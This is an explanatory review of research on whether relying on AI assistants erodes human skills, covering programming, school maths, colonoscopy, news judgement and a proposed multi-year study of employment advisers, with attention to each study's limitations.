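*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67% (d = 0.74). The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

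The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. Screen recordings showed that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, while people with it spent less time actively coding, which may explain the gap. These results are fairly direct evidence for the first step, and debugging is close to the skill needed to catch an AI's mistakes.

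The four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to find their errors or confirm that their code worked scored lowest, averaging 24%, compared with 39% for the four who had it write everything and 65% for the seven who asked only about concepts. These groups are tiny and self-selected, but the results suggest that relying on the assistant to check code may reduce learning as much as relying on it to write the code.

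*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In a study of 120 students by Barcaui, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

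Contractor and Reyes, also in Fan's review, found the opposite. Access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 students by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked the assistant to explain things.

The risk of losing skill is greater for people who would have done the work themselves. Students who don't use AI usually do the exercise themselves, but the shift manager would not otherwise be practising employment law. If the assistant explains how sick pay works and she reads the explanation, she may end up better able to check its next answer.

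### Evidence from hospitals and workplaces

The best-known evidence from professional work comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

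The study by Budzyń and colleagues was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in adenoma detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

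A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no different from their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

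This trial wasn't randomised either, and it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The AI hadn't helped them find more polyps while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether experienced doctors lose skill.

Self-reports mostly suggest that using the assistant weakens these skills. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers interviewed said that they learned less deeply through AI than through reading and trial and error. Some protected themselves with rules, such as never using a function they hadn't understood. These accounts help explain how people might lose practice, but people are poor judges of what AI does for them.

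### Misjudging the benefit

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, who overestimated how much time a chatbot would save on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a short thank-you message. People expected to save 55.7 seconds per task on average. When other people did the tasks, those with the chatbot were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions they were 10 seconds slower, largely because writing a prompt took longer than doing the task.

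In the third study by Yu and colleagues, using the chatbot made people more likely to use it again and worse at judging its benefit. People were randomly assigned to do two tasks with the chatbot or alone, then chose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to recognize that the easy tasks were quicker without it.

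Some of this may be inertia, since people often keep using the method they have just used. The study lasted minutes, and asking an assistant to do a sum is very different from asking it whether to resign. But if the same thing happens over months, people will hand over work even when they gain nothing from it, and they will lose practice at doing it themselves.

People can also mistake what they do with AI for what they can do alone. In Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people put objects in order from logical clues, and some could pay a small price to have the AI reveal a position. For the people who had this option, performance while help was available overpredicted performance afterwards. An employer who saw only their assisted work would have overestimated their skill, and perhaps they would have too.

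### Which skills checking needs

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more. The shift manager doesn't have to work out mortgage interest by hand, because a calculator can confirm the assistant's figure. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember the exact syntax of a function, but to still need debugging, code reading and an understanding of the main concepts to supervise AI. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for this reason, so forgotten syntax can't explain the lower scores.

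*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, offers a more general rule. Delegation can be quite safe where an easy, limited check exists, but open-ended checking can take nearly as much competence as doing the work. In the shift manager's case, the notice period is easy to check, but noticing that the answer leaves out sick pay means thinking of sick pay unprompted, which is most of what writing a good answer would have required.

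Liu and colleagues add that a skill can matter because other skills build on it. A calculator can do fractions, but a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the third step, that people with less skill catch fewer errors. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs. They readily noticed faults that made a test fail. When a faulty program passed the tests, they resolved the fault in only about a quarter to a half of the tasks, and many who missed it were confident that the program was correct. People who rated their Python skills more highly supervised the agent better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. This is a correlation in a small group who rated their own skill, but it suggests that practice in using AI does not replace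 knowledge of the subject.

Most users never had a lawyer's or doctor's skills, so they cannot lose them. The larger danger may be that too few trainees become the specialists that developers and researchers depend on. Fan points out that usage data from AI companies mostly show skilled people using what they already know, so such a shortage would not appear in the data until late.

### Coach or crutch

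The effect on skill depends a good deal on how the assistant helps. In Bastani's trial, a third group of students used the same GPT-4 model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better than the control group during practice, and their later exam scores showed no detectable loss. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues that Fan also reviews, 968 adults practised responding to other people with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect. Responding with empathy is also much closer to giving advice than doing fractions is.

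Asking for more effort doesn't always help. Alsaiari and colleagues randomly varied the feedback given to 329 students over a semester. Students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work of those given only questions to reflect on, because beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. A mixture of the two produced the best results.

The timing of AI help may matter more than the amount. Wu and colleagues made AI requests cheaper for some participants, who asked for help about twice as often and improved somewhat less than people without AI. The evidence for both differences was weak. Across participants, those who worked on a puzzle for a larger share of the time before asking improved more, but improvement was not correlated with how often they asked.

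*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study presented at the CHI conference in 2026, asked 67 people to tell real news items from fake ones in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The researchers say an AI's manner determines whether it acts "as a coach, versus as a crutch", in the words of MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

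The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. On new items judged just afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Both sessions' scores were measured after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News describes the drop as a decline from before the study began. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. The larger drop may therefore reflect tiredness or brief dependence on the chatbot rather than a loss of skill. The study also had no group that did the task without AI, so it cannot rule out that the later items were harder.

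The evidence for coaching is even weaker. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation and better afterwards. But Rani and colleagues did not assign conversational styles at random. They examined 21 styles, and the link between guiding questions and later accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.047). About one in 20 such tests would reach significance by chance alone. Asking people how confident they were also sounds like good coaching, but it was associated with worse judgement afterwards. The hint-giving tutor in Bastani's trial is much stronger evidence that design can preserve skill.

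Several assistants have a learning mode, but Fan found no public evaluation of whether any of them improves learning, and users may not choose one anyway. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that a coding agent helped students finish their first task, but they understood the code less well than with a chatbot and still preferred the agent. The shift manager wants to know what to do about her job and would probably not welcome a course in employment law. An assistant could still ask her which of her payments depend on being employed before it gives its view. That would take her a minute and might give her a question she could use again.

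### A study that lasts years

Ten minutes or even 45 days is very short compared with a career. Effects might build up as people practise less, or fade as they learn which work to keep for themselves. Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, including delayed tests and new kinds of problem. Fan would also randomly vary whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback on people's own attempts.

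Researchers could study checking by recruiting trainee and experienced advisers on employment and benefits. One group of workplaces would get an assistant that answers at once, another would get one that first asks for the adviser's own draft, and a third would start a year later, to provide at least a year's comparison without AI. Every six months, the advisers would write advice on a new case without help. They would also look for faults that specialists had planted in finished advice, such as a missing warning about sick pay, once alone and once with the assistant. At the end, some would work without the assistant for a month to test whether any lost skill came back.

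Fan expects effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in ordinary use. The study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or nearly 2,400 if a third dropped out. It would need still more because colleagues in the same workplace resemble each other. Over several years, the study would test a way of working with AI rather than a particular model.

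If the advisers who got instant answers became worse at writing advice and also missed more of the planted faults, that would strongly support all three steps. If their writing got worse but they still found the faults, they would have lost a skill that checking doesn't need.
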